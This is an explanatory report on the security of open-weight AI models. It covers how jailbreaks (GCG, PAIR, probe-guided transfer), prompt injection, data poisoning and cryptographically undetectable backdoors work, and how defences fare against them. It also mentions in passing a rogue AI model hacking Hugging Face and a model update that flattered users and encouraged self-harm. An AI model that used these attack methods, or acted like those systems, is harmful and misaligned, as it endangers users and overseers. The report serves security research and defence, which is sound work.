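# Security vulnerabilities of openly available AI models and the software that runs them

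## What is made public when a model is open, and who could exploit it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, called weights, and only in small part from a programmer's instructions. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, usually on a model hub (a website, such as Hugging Face, where people post and download models). A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. In August 2026, Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* described the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed, and named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as open-weight models that rival the top American systems.

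Once a model is published, strangers can inspect it, alter it, post the altered version and rehearse attacks on it in private. People disagree about how much this weakens the security of AI systems, partly because they mean different things by "open" and have different victims in mind. An attacker may study a public model only because it resembles their real target, such as a system that handles payments or medical records.

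### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The model's weights determine how it calculates these probabilities. Training code prepares the training data and runs the training that produces the weights. Using the finished model also requires software that loads the weights into memory, passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Software for training, loading or serving a model is called a framework.

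| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public | Public |
| Training data | Private | Usually private | Public, wholly or for the most part |
| Training code | Private | Usually private | Public |
| Loading and serving software | The developer runs it, out of sight | Public; the user runs it | Public; the user runs it |

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one where outsiders can observe only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The hidden procedure in between may involve several models, with further processing before and after them. When Claude declines a request, the user therefore cannot be sure whether the weights or a separate filter produced the refusal. The paper considers a model open-weight only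 if the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the model's probabilities for any input.

Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, in October 2026. Developers can download its weights and customise it, according to News' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), and two desktop computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chips are enough to run it. Days earlier, Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it is keeping closed. An older model, Mistral Large 3, released in France in December 2025, shows more clearly what open-weight developers typically hold back. The European Open Source AI Index, which records which parts of a model developers have released, lists its weights as public but finds no information on the training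 data and no training code.

Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is fully open. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) in *Apertus 1.5*, the released material includes the weights of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version, snapshots from intermediate stages of training, the datasets, and the code for training and evaluation, including their modified copy of the Megatron-LM framework. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the final models, which leaves a record and gives the developers a way to send updates.

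Even developers of "fully open" models don't always make everything public. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) points out that they often train these models partly on text written by other, less transparent models. Some withhold part of the data for legal reasons, and some publish only a list of web addresses, whose contents can change later. Other models are open in some parts and closed in others. Spain's ALIA, for example, has open weights and training code but closed data. The Model Openness Framework, described in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), offers a finer scale that separates 17 components and sorts models into three classes.

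Most models labelled "open source" are only open-weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, since their developers publish neither the training code nor the datasets. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls this concession contested, and Zingg and colleagues reject it as too loose. For security, whether the weights can be downloaded matters more than the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that access to the weights is what allows someone to repurpose a model, and that legal restrictions are hard to enforce once the weights have been released.

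### Two kinds of access

White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and internal calculations. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how a small change to any input would move the output towards the one they want, make that change, and repeat the process until the attack works. Someone preparing an attack on Muse Spark Open could do this on their own hardware.

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. An attacker on Claude, for example, has to try something, look at the answer and try again. This is slower but can still work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Unlike queries to a copy the attacker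 has downloaded, these go through the operator's server, where the operator can log them, limit them or close the account.

NIST defines "white-box" more strictly than common usage does. In its taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, while an attacker who knows the weights but not the data is "gray-box". An attacker on a typical open-weight model is therefore gray-box, and only a fully open model comes close to the white-box worst case. Zingg and colleagues use "white-box" for attacks that need only the weights, which is the more useful definition when the issue is the publication of weights.

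Researchers usually score attacks of either kind by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated test. If a model gives harmful help on 40 of 100 forbidden requests, the rate is 40%. The rate depends on who or what judges the results and on how many tries count as one attempt, so rates from two experiments are often not comparable.

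### Safeguards, fine-tuning and transfer

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when training has taught a model to decline requests for weapon designs. Others are outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, or staff who look for misuse and suspend accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that users who run their own copy of an open model can trivially switch off external filters, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the weights. Safeguards can also hinder people with legitimate requests. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Business Standard reported, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model for its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

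Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It costs much less than training from scratch, and most of the work is ordinary engineering. A model made by fine-tuning or otherwise changing a public model is called a derivative model. One example is BgGPT, a Bulgarian model made by further training Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

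A surrogate model is one that an attacker can examine and use in place of the real target to prepare an attack. If the attack then works on the target, it has transferred. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who trained an imitation of the model in ProofPoint's email protection system, learned from the imitation how to get past it, and used what they had learned against the real system. This was a demonstration and led to no known criminal attack. An attacker whose target resembles a published model can download a surrogate instead of building one, as these researchers had to.

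### Four adversaries

Zingg and colleagues sort attackers by the point at which they can reach the model.

An inference-time adversary can influence a model only through its inputs. One method is jailbreaking, which uses inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process for someone else. In the paper's example, a vendor hides text on a product page so that AI shopping agents buy the more expensive item.

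An outsider can also attack a model through its training data or its distribution. Poisoning means planting data in a training set to change what the model learns. The attacker posts material on a forum or website from which developers are likely to collect data, without knowing whether or when they will collect it. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Alternatively, an attacker can download published weights, alter them and post the result on a site that looks like the original developer's. Users can detect the change by comparing the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the one the developer publishes, though Zingg and colleagues doubt that everyone knows to do this.

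A malicious insider works for the developer and has to avoid detection by colleagues, code review and tests before release. An engineer might add training examples that make the model write insecure code.

The last potential attacker is a dishonest developer, who controls everything about the model and wants it to pass audits while working against its users. An example is an agent that secretly sends its users' data to the developer.

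Openness affects these four attackers to very different degrees. It gives the hostile user white-box access, which makes attacks easier. Data poisoning also works against closed models, since their developers collect text from the web too, but an attacker needs the original weights to republish altered ones. The insider already has access, so publication adds little to what they can do. Openness gives users some protection against the dishonest developer, who, as Zingg and colleagues note, cannot quietly substitute a different model for one that the user runs locally. Users still have to trust that the weights came from the published data and code, because they cannot rebuild the model and compare the results as they can with open-source software.

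This scheme poorly fits one important group, people who download a model, strip out its safeguards and use the result themselves. They fall outside the definition of the hostile user because they act on the weights, and they differ from the outsider who republishes a model because they deceive nobody about where it came from. Zingg and colleagues still discuss them alongside the hostile user, which is reasonable because both want the same forbidden help. But attacks by input and attacks on the weights call for different defences and different experiments.

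### Who is harmed

A vulnerability in a model sometimes, but not always, puts the model's users in danger. If a company installs a republished copy of a model that contains a backdoor, or its assistant obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the company bears the loss and has a strong reason to fix the problem.

The victim may instead be the operator of a related private system. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes Meta's Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter version derived from Muse Spark ("parameter" is another word for weight). Meta released Muse Glimmer's weights in August 2026, two months before it opened a larger model in the series. A firm that fine-tunes a public model and offers the result only through its own website is in a similar position, because its private model is closely related to a public one. An attacker can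 practise on the public model, possibly without the operator's knowledge, but only experiments can show whether this helps against the private one.

Open models can also harm people who never use an AI system. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The abuser runs the altered copy and would gain nothing by repairing it. Careful users who update their own copies protect no one else, as Zingg and colleagues point out for jailbreaks in general. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open model that others have downloaded. OpenAI withdrew a flawed update of its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say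 was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

### Deliberate and accidental change

A published model can behave in ways its developer never intended, either because someone tampered with it or because nobody was checking. Tampering means deliberately changing a model's weights or internal state to cause such behavior. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

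Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. On this evidence, a hospital that fine-tuned a public model on discharge letters could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the letters contained nothing harmful. Compression may also weaken safeguards. Engineers often fit a model onto smaller hardware by storing each weight with fewer digits, a step called quantisation. This changes the weights set in training, so only a test of the compressed copy can show whether the safeguards still work. Because open-weight models often pass through several organisations that each make changes, the one that finally deploys a model may not know which safeguards remain.

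Three questions about open models need separate evidence. The first is whether they are easier to attack, meaning that someone who can read a model's weights finds working attacks more often or with fewer resources than someone who can only send it inputs. The second is whether they are easier to alter, on purpose or by accident, and whether the next user can tell. The third is whether they are useful for attacking something else, such as a private system whose weights the attacker has never seen. A 90% attack success rate on a downloaded model is relevant to the first question, but someone has to try the same attack on the private system to learn whether it transfers.

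## Arguments from theory: what access to the weights gives attackers and defenders

### Why publication might make a system safer

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, since a key is short and its owner can quickly replace it. Security engineers still judge designs by Kerckhoffs's principle and distrust any system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works.

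Open-source programmers make the stronger claim that publication improves a system. In 1998 Eric Raymond argued that with enough independent reviewers, someone will find each bug easy to spot. The record of ordinary software supports this only in part. When the security engineer Marcus Ranum released a public firewall toolkit, more than 2,000 sites used it, but only ten people sent him comments or fixes. Zingg and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Guido Schryen that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

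Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, is hard to apply to a language model because no part of the model corresponds to a key. The safeguards added in training are spread through the same weights as everything else the model learned, so a developer who publishes the weights keeps nothing secret. Closed developers don't satisfy the principle either, because their secret is an enormous file that, if stolen, can't be replaced the way a key can.

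### Four differences from ordinary software

Zingg and colleagues accept the case for openness where code is concerned, and give four reasons why it carries over poorly to language models.

Users can't check where a model's weights came from by rebuilding the model, because nobody can reproduce the training exactly. Retraining a large model is too expensive for almost everyone. Training on current hardware is also not deterministic, so the same code and data would produce different weights the second time.

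Models are also hard to patch. Most software fixes change a few lines of code, and app stores and package managers deliver them automatically. Developers can try to remove a flaw from a model by fine-tuning or by "unlearning" (training meant to erase particular knowledge), but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is the only sure way to remove a particular flaw, but even a model trained on harmless data can produce harmful text. No established channel delivers updates to copies that people run offline, and a fix for the original model may not work on a fine-tuned copy.

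The person running a vulnerable model may be using it to harm others, as with the altered image generators, and have no wish to fix it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that before releasing a model, developers must assume attackers will tamper with it and test it accordingly.

The fourth difference is that weights are hard to interpret. Programmers write source code for other people to read, but no one can predict how a model will behave by reading its weights. The training data is too large to examine in depth, even with automated tools. Few people have the skills to review a model, which weakens the argument that many reviewers will find its flaws. This obscurity also hinders some attackers, since someone who poisons a training set can't easily predict the effect.

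Closed models are just as hard to reproduce and interpret, so these difficulties reduce the benefit of publication but don't show that it does any damage. The case that openness is harmful depends on patching and on who the victims are. If the developer of a closed model can't repair the weights, it can still put a filter in front of them or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can do neither for copies that other people hold.

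### Replies to the ETH Zurich argument

Zingg and colleagues themselves supply some of the best replies. Researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses by studying open-weight models, and then applied it to closed ones. Users can also run vulnerability scanners on a model they have downloaded. This is a good reason to have open models for research, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model, because researchers can study many kinds of flaw in a less capable one.

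Verification may also improve. In verifiable training, an outsider checks that a developer carried out the training run it describes. This has worked for models of about one billion parameters but is not yet efficient enough for the largest. In attested training, the model is trained inside protected hardware, which signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. So far this is practical only for small models and for fine-tuning, and the user has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. The public can check the signed record only if the code, data and weights are all available. If attested training becomes practical for large models, publishing all three will have a security benefit that publishing the weights alone does not.

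Reviewers can also still read the ordinary code that comes with a model. Zingg and colleagues mention models on Hugging Face that came with malicious loading scripts, and public review can catch this sort of problem.

They nevertheless think attackers have the advantage in jailbreaks and prompt injection. Finding a flaw depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and an attacker may have more to gain from using it. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and they call for research to measure how much risk each open component adds.

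### What the weights tell an attacker

A simple example, a hypothetical filter for fraudulent payments, shows why weights are useful to an attacker. The filter uses 1,000 numerical features of each payment, such as its amount and the time of day. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the payment if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1 without making the payment look odd.

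Changing one feature by 0.1 moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can change each feature in the direction that lowers the score. Changing all 1,000 features this way lowers it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. A fraudulent payment that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5 and goes through.

Without the signs, the attacker has to guess, and about half the changes push the wrong way, so they mostly cancel out. The typical net change (one standard deviation) is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The payment still scores near 0.5, and trying again with new guesses hardly helps, because a drop of 0.5 is almost 16 standard deviations away. With changes of the same size to the same payment, the attacker who knew the signs moved the score about 32 times as far.

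An attacker who can only send payments to the filter can learn the signs of the weights if the filter returns its score. They submit one payment, then resubmit it 1,000 times, changing a different feature each time. If the score rises, that feature's weight is positive. After 1,001 queries they know as much as someone who has read the weights. Testing several features together could reduce the number of queries. Returning only "blocked" or "allowed" gives the operator little protection, because the attacker needs only about a dozen more queries to find a borderline payment, where changing a single feature shows which way that feature pushes the score.

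| What the attacker has | Queries to the operator | Movement of the score |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0 | 1.0 |
| Scores, with no limit on queries | 1,001 | 1.0 |
| Scores, with a limit of 100 queries | 100 | about 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | about 0.03, in either direction |

With a limit of 100 queries, the attacker can learn the signs of only 99 features, which is too few to get the payment through. The limit works only if the operator can also stop the attacker from opening ten more accounts. If the operator publishes the weights, the limit is useless, because the attacker can read the signs from a downloaded copy and send the real system a single payment prepared in advance.

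The same arithmetic shows how a related public model could help an attacker. Suppose the operator's filter is a private, fine-tuned version of a public one, and 90% of the signs are unchanged. An attacker who uses the public signs gets 900 changes right and 100 wrong, which lowers the score by 0.8. If only 60% of the signs match, the score falls by 0.2, which is six times the typical result of guessing but not enough for this payment.

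Defenders can use the weights too. Since no permitted set of changes can move the score by more than 1.0, a payment that started above 1.0 cannot get through. The operator could send every payment that scores between −1.0 and 0 to a human reviewer and know that no disguised fraud lies below that range. But the operator of a closed system can do this calculation in private, and publishing the weights lets both outside researchers and attackers do it too.

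In real models with many layers, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker has to recalculate after every step. An attacker with the weights can compute the effects of all the features at once, with little more computation than running the model takes. An attacker without them has to estimate the effects through further queries, but may not need to estimate them all, which fits the low query counts in the NIST taxonomy. Text is harder for both because they can't change a word by 0.1. An attacker with the weights can use them to find promising replacements, but then has to test them.

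### Does it help to hide whether a model has defences?

Attackers can use a surrogate model to get around both secret weights and query limits. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines how much such an attacker gains from knowing whether the target model's developer has defended it.

Fenaux and colleagues studied attacks on image classifiers that alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it. The defended models came from a public collection of models built to resist such changes, for example through training on altered pictures. The researchers gathered 190 models and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. They prepared nine kinds of attack on 18 of the remaining models (the surrogates) and tried them on the other 163 (the targets). They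 used two standard sets of pictures, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger ones in 1,000 categories).

The table gives the share of pictures that the targets misclassified, averaged over all nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one that ranked in the middle for robustness.

| Pictures | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
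| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the defender's choice of a defended or undefended model. On ImageNet, the exceptions were two of the weakest attacks. The robustness of the defended surrogate made no consistent difference. Earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.2 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 4.6 for the best attack from an undefended surrogate.

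Fenaux and colleagues then used these results to compare two games. In the simultaneous game, the attacker and the defender each choose a defended or an undefended model without knowing the other's choice. In the other game, the defender announces its choice before the attacker chooses.

Results for one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, illustrate how the games differ. On ImageNet, an undefended target misclassifies 58.16% of pictures if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and 34.84% if the surrogate is defended. A defended target misclassifies 30.01% with an undefended surrogate and 36.41% with a defended one. A defender who has to announce the choice should pick the defended model, and the attacker will respond with a defended surrogate, giving an error rate of 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by randomly using the undefended model about 22% of the time,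 because the attacker will then sometimes prepare for the wrong target. The expected error rate is then 36.07%, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than with disclosure.

Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure left the defender no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

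These effects are small. Under the rules of the games, disclosure can never help the defender, because a defender who discloses its choice must commit to one model, while one who keeps it secret can choose at random. The study's main finding is therefore how much disclosure hurts the defender. The mathematics of such games also implies that a defender could publish the odds of choosing each model, here 22% and 78%, and lose nothing as long as the actual choice stayed secret. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random choice acting as the secret key.

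The study examines disclosing whether a model has a defence, which reveals much less than publishing its weights. An attacker who has the target's weights doesn't need a surrogate, so the harm the study measured, one percentage point or less, is weak evidence about the harm from an open release. Its results on image classifiers also don't show how well attacks transfer between language models, which other researchers have measured directly.

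### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A user who distrusts a model's developer can search the weights for a backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no feasible search would find one.

In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm can then sell this service to applicants.

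Goldwasser and colleagues give two ways to build such a backdoor. The simpler one works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a component that checks each application for a valid signature hidden in its details and takes over the decision when it finds one. A bank that tests the model by sending it applications will never trigger the component, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But the construction is not designed to hide the component from someone who reads the weights, so white-box access could help the bank find it.

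The other construction withstands white-box access. It applies to a small network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden layer's outputs into a decision. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its random weights, adds up the results and takes the cosine of the total. The dishonest firm draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret regularity. When the firm adds its key to an application, this regularity shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output and so flips the decision.

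To anyone without the key, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Under the theorem, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem, so a working detector for this backdoor would also threaten that encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for a network with ReLUs, a more common type of hidden unit, based on a different hardness assumption.

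In the second construction, the firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It could even prove that it had run the right code. Publishing the code, data and random numbers would therefore not expose the backdoor unless someone could verify where the random numbers came from. To prevent the tampering, the bank could supply the random numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly. Zingg and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for training data, in which the developer commits to a dataset in advance and a public source of random numbers determines which parts to use and in what order.

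The theorem rules out a detector that works on every possible backdoor. Experiments are needed to measure how well detectors work on the backdoors that people actually plant. The theorem does not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that someone could plant one in them. These models have many layers, and training changes the weights throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoor could survive such training, although they prove that the signature version can be made to survive it. The attacker also has to control the random numbers used in training, which someone posting poisoned text on a website does not. Anyone who sees an application both before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other and obtain the white-box backdoor's key.

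*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who can only poison the training data are in a weaker position. The argument covers attackers who teach a model its trigger through labelled examples alone. If the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model won't learn it either, and the attack fails. Tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this reasoning. With a learnable secret rule, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, and with a cryptographically hard one both stayed at chance.

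Kaneko's defender has to obtain examples of the trigger, perhaps from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an attack, because reading the weights does not by itself provide them. The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also doesn't cover someone who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as people who republish altered models can.

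### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One method that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny alteration no longer decides the outcome. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations, and too much noise ruins the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

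*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger method for some tasks. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from earlier work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums, and its numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two answers, in which u cancels out. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong less than half the time. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user almost certainly gets the right result without learning which sums were faulty.

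The method extends to models whose correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as the payment filter, where the right output is close to a weighted sum of the features. Given a suspicious input, the defender queries the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, then extrapolates from those answers instead of trusting the model's answer on the suspicious input. Since the model is accurate on most inputs, random ones are unlikely to hit the backdoor. The defender repeats the process and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, but the error does. For a model with 1,000 features, the basic guarantee of an answer within 0.1 of the correct one requires the original model to be accurate to within 0.000005 on almost all random inputs.

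Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for answers that follow a polynomial and for some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. Their results hold whatever the attacker does to the model, as long as it remains accurate on average. The task's correct answers must follow one of these patterns, however. Nobody has shown that safe replies to arbitrary requests do, so the method offers no guarantee for a general-purpose language model. Where it applies, the method needs only the model's answers to queries, so it protects the user of a closed model just as well as someone who has downloaded the weights.

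## Experiments on transfer: finding weaknesses in a public model and testing them on a private one

### A private model with a public ancestor

A company might fine-tune a public model into an assistant for its customers and keep the new weights private. An attacker can look for inputs that defeat the public model's safeguards, then send those inputs to the assistant.

This attack depends on how much of the original model survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the public weights and usually leaves most of the model's internal workings in place, so weaknesses may survive too. In the payment-filter example, an attacker who knew 90% of the signs kept most of the benefit of knowing them all. But attackers tune these inputs closely to one model, and a small change to the weights could stop them from working. Many companies build on the same few public models, so if weaknesses do transfer,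 one set of inputs might work against all of those companies' models.

### Searching with gradients

Most of the experiments start from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Andy Zou and co-authors published in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse, and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. If x is the request with the added string and y is the agreeable opening, the search maximises p(y | x), the probability that the reply begins with y. In practice it does this by minimising the loss, −log p(y | x), which falls from 6.9 to 0.7 as the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5.

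The program uses the weights to compute the gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement would change the loss. It then runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may begin by agreeing to a harmful request, then refuse or produce something harmless. Researchers therefore have a second model or a person judge the whole reply.

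The search now takes less computation. On Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023, Xu and colleagues needed an average of 305 steps per request, compared with 604 for an improved version of GCG from 2025. At six to seven seconds a step, 305 steps take about half an hour on one graphics processor.

Zou and his co-authors also found that some of their strings worked on models they had not used in the search, including closed ones. Researchers had already seen similar transfer with image classifiers, where images altered to fool a public model often fool its fine-tuned versions too.

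### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks carry over in the same way. Their main comparison covers eight public chat models from Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baichuan, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters each. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming exercises and one of school mathematics problems. In their tests, the attacker can study the original model freely but gets no replies from the fine-tuned one while preparing the attack.

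They report a transfer success rate, which is the share of all prepared prompts that get harmful answers from both the original and the private model. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 prompts and 70 of them work on the original. Of those 70, 49 also work on the private model, as do 6 of the 30 that failed on the original. The transfer success rate is 49%, while the ordinary attack success rate on the private model is 55%. An attacker who sends the private model only the 70 prompts that worked on the original succeeds 70% of the time. A low transfer success rate can therefore mean that fine-tuning stopped the prompts from working, or merely that few of them worked on the original.

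Tan and colleagues used GCG to prepare prompts on different models, then tested them on fine-tuned variants. Prompts prepared on a variant's original model worked markedly more often than those prepared on unrelated models. This is good evidence that variants inherit weaknesses from their originals. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general, but that would help prompts from every source, so it would not explain the difference.

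The paper's first version, from December 2025, used four of the models to compare attackers with different knowledge. The table gives the transfer success rate, averaged over each model's five variants.

| Attack | What the attacker can study | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | The private weights | 47.4% | 38.8% | 50.4% | 36.0% |
| GCG | The public original | 24.4% | 12.4% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
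| PAIR | Replies only | 0% | 0% | 67.0% | 34.4% |
| Probe-Guided Projection | The public original | 60.4% | 51.2% | 86.8% | 65.4% |

The two GCG rows use the same method, so the difference between them measures how much access to the private weights helps an attacker. An attacker with only the public original was about a third to a half as successful as one with the private weights. PAIR, in which a second language model writes prompts and revises them after reading the replies, did better than GCG on the public original for two models and failed completely on the other two.

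Probe-Guided Projection is Tan and colleagues' own attack. The attacker fine-tunes a few copies of the original model and records which jailbreaks still work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise these jailbreaks from the original model's internal calculations, and steers the search towards prompts that the probe predicts will still work after fine-tuning. It beat GCG even when GCG had the private weights, because it is a better attack, not because the public weights are more useful than the private ones.

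In the revised paper, the attack's success rates on these four models rose to between 67% and 89%. AutoDAN, an older attack that evolves prompts by trial and selection and had access to the private weights, still beat it on four of the eight models.

For each target, the researchers built the attack from the other four variants of the same original model, without using the target's own training data. Some of the datasets resemble each other, which could inflate the results. But on Llama 2 7B, the attack did as well against the mathematics variant, whose dataset does not closely resemble any of the other four, as against a variant trained on general instructions (69% each).

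### What the public model reveals about transfer

The probes suggest that some of what determines whether a prompt will survive is visible in the public model before fine-tuning. In the first version, four kinds of probe predicted transfer on Llama 2 7B with accuracies of 78% to 93%. Accuracy is lower, about 75%, on a fine-tuned variant left out of the probe's training, which is closer to the attacker's real situation.

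Probes that predicted accurately did not always produce good attacks. Prompts found with the most accurate probe, at 92.7%, transferred only 3% of the time, compared with 59% for a linear probe with 91.4% accuracy. When Tan and colleagues used the probe to guide a gradient search on Llama 2 7B, the average transfer success rate rose from 24.4% to 56.6%, which is better evidence that the probes have found something real.

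The two versions of the paper give different results on how closely the public model must be related to the target. In the first, prompts prepared on five other public models worked on variants of Llama 2 7B at most 4% of the time, compared with 54% to 69% for prompts prepared on Llama 2 7B itself. Even prompts from Llama 2 13B, a larger model in the same series, rarely worked. In the revision, prompts prepared on a model other than the one the target was derived from often worked more than 60% of the time. The target's own original was still usually the best source, though prompts from Alibaba's Qwen 7B against a DeepSeek variant were an exception.

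One possible reason is that the revised attack mostly mutates the wording of a prompt instead of following gradients. A filter for unnatural text did not change its success rate, so the prompts seem to read like ordinary language. Such prompts may exploit weaknesses that many models share, whereas a string of odd tokens depends on the details of one model.

This disagreement matters for judging the risk of releasing a model openly. If only a private model's ancestor works as a surrogate, publishing that ancestor exposes its private descendants to a danger they would not otherwise face. If any of several public models can serve as a surrogate, withholding one of them protects the descendants much less.

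### Finding out which model a company started from

Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the private model's ancestor. Sometimes the ancestor is public, as with BgGPT, which is based on Gemma 2. When a company doesn't disclose it, an outsider may be able to infer it from the model's answers. The paper cites a statistical method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin for testing which model an interface is serving, and one by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena for testing whether one model derives from another. The basic idea is to send the same prompts to the private model and several public ones, then look for a public model whose answers match the private model's more often than an unrelated model's would.

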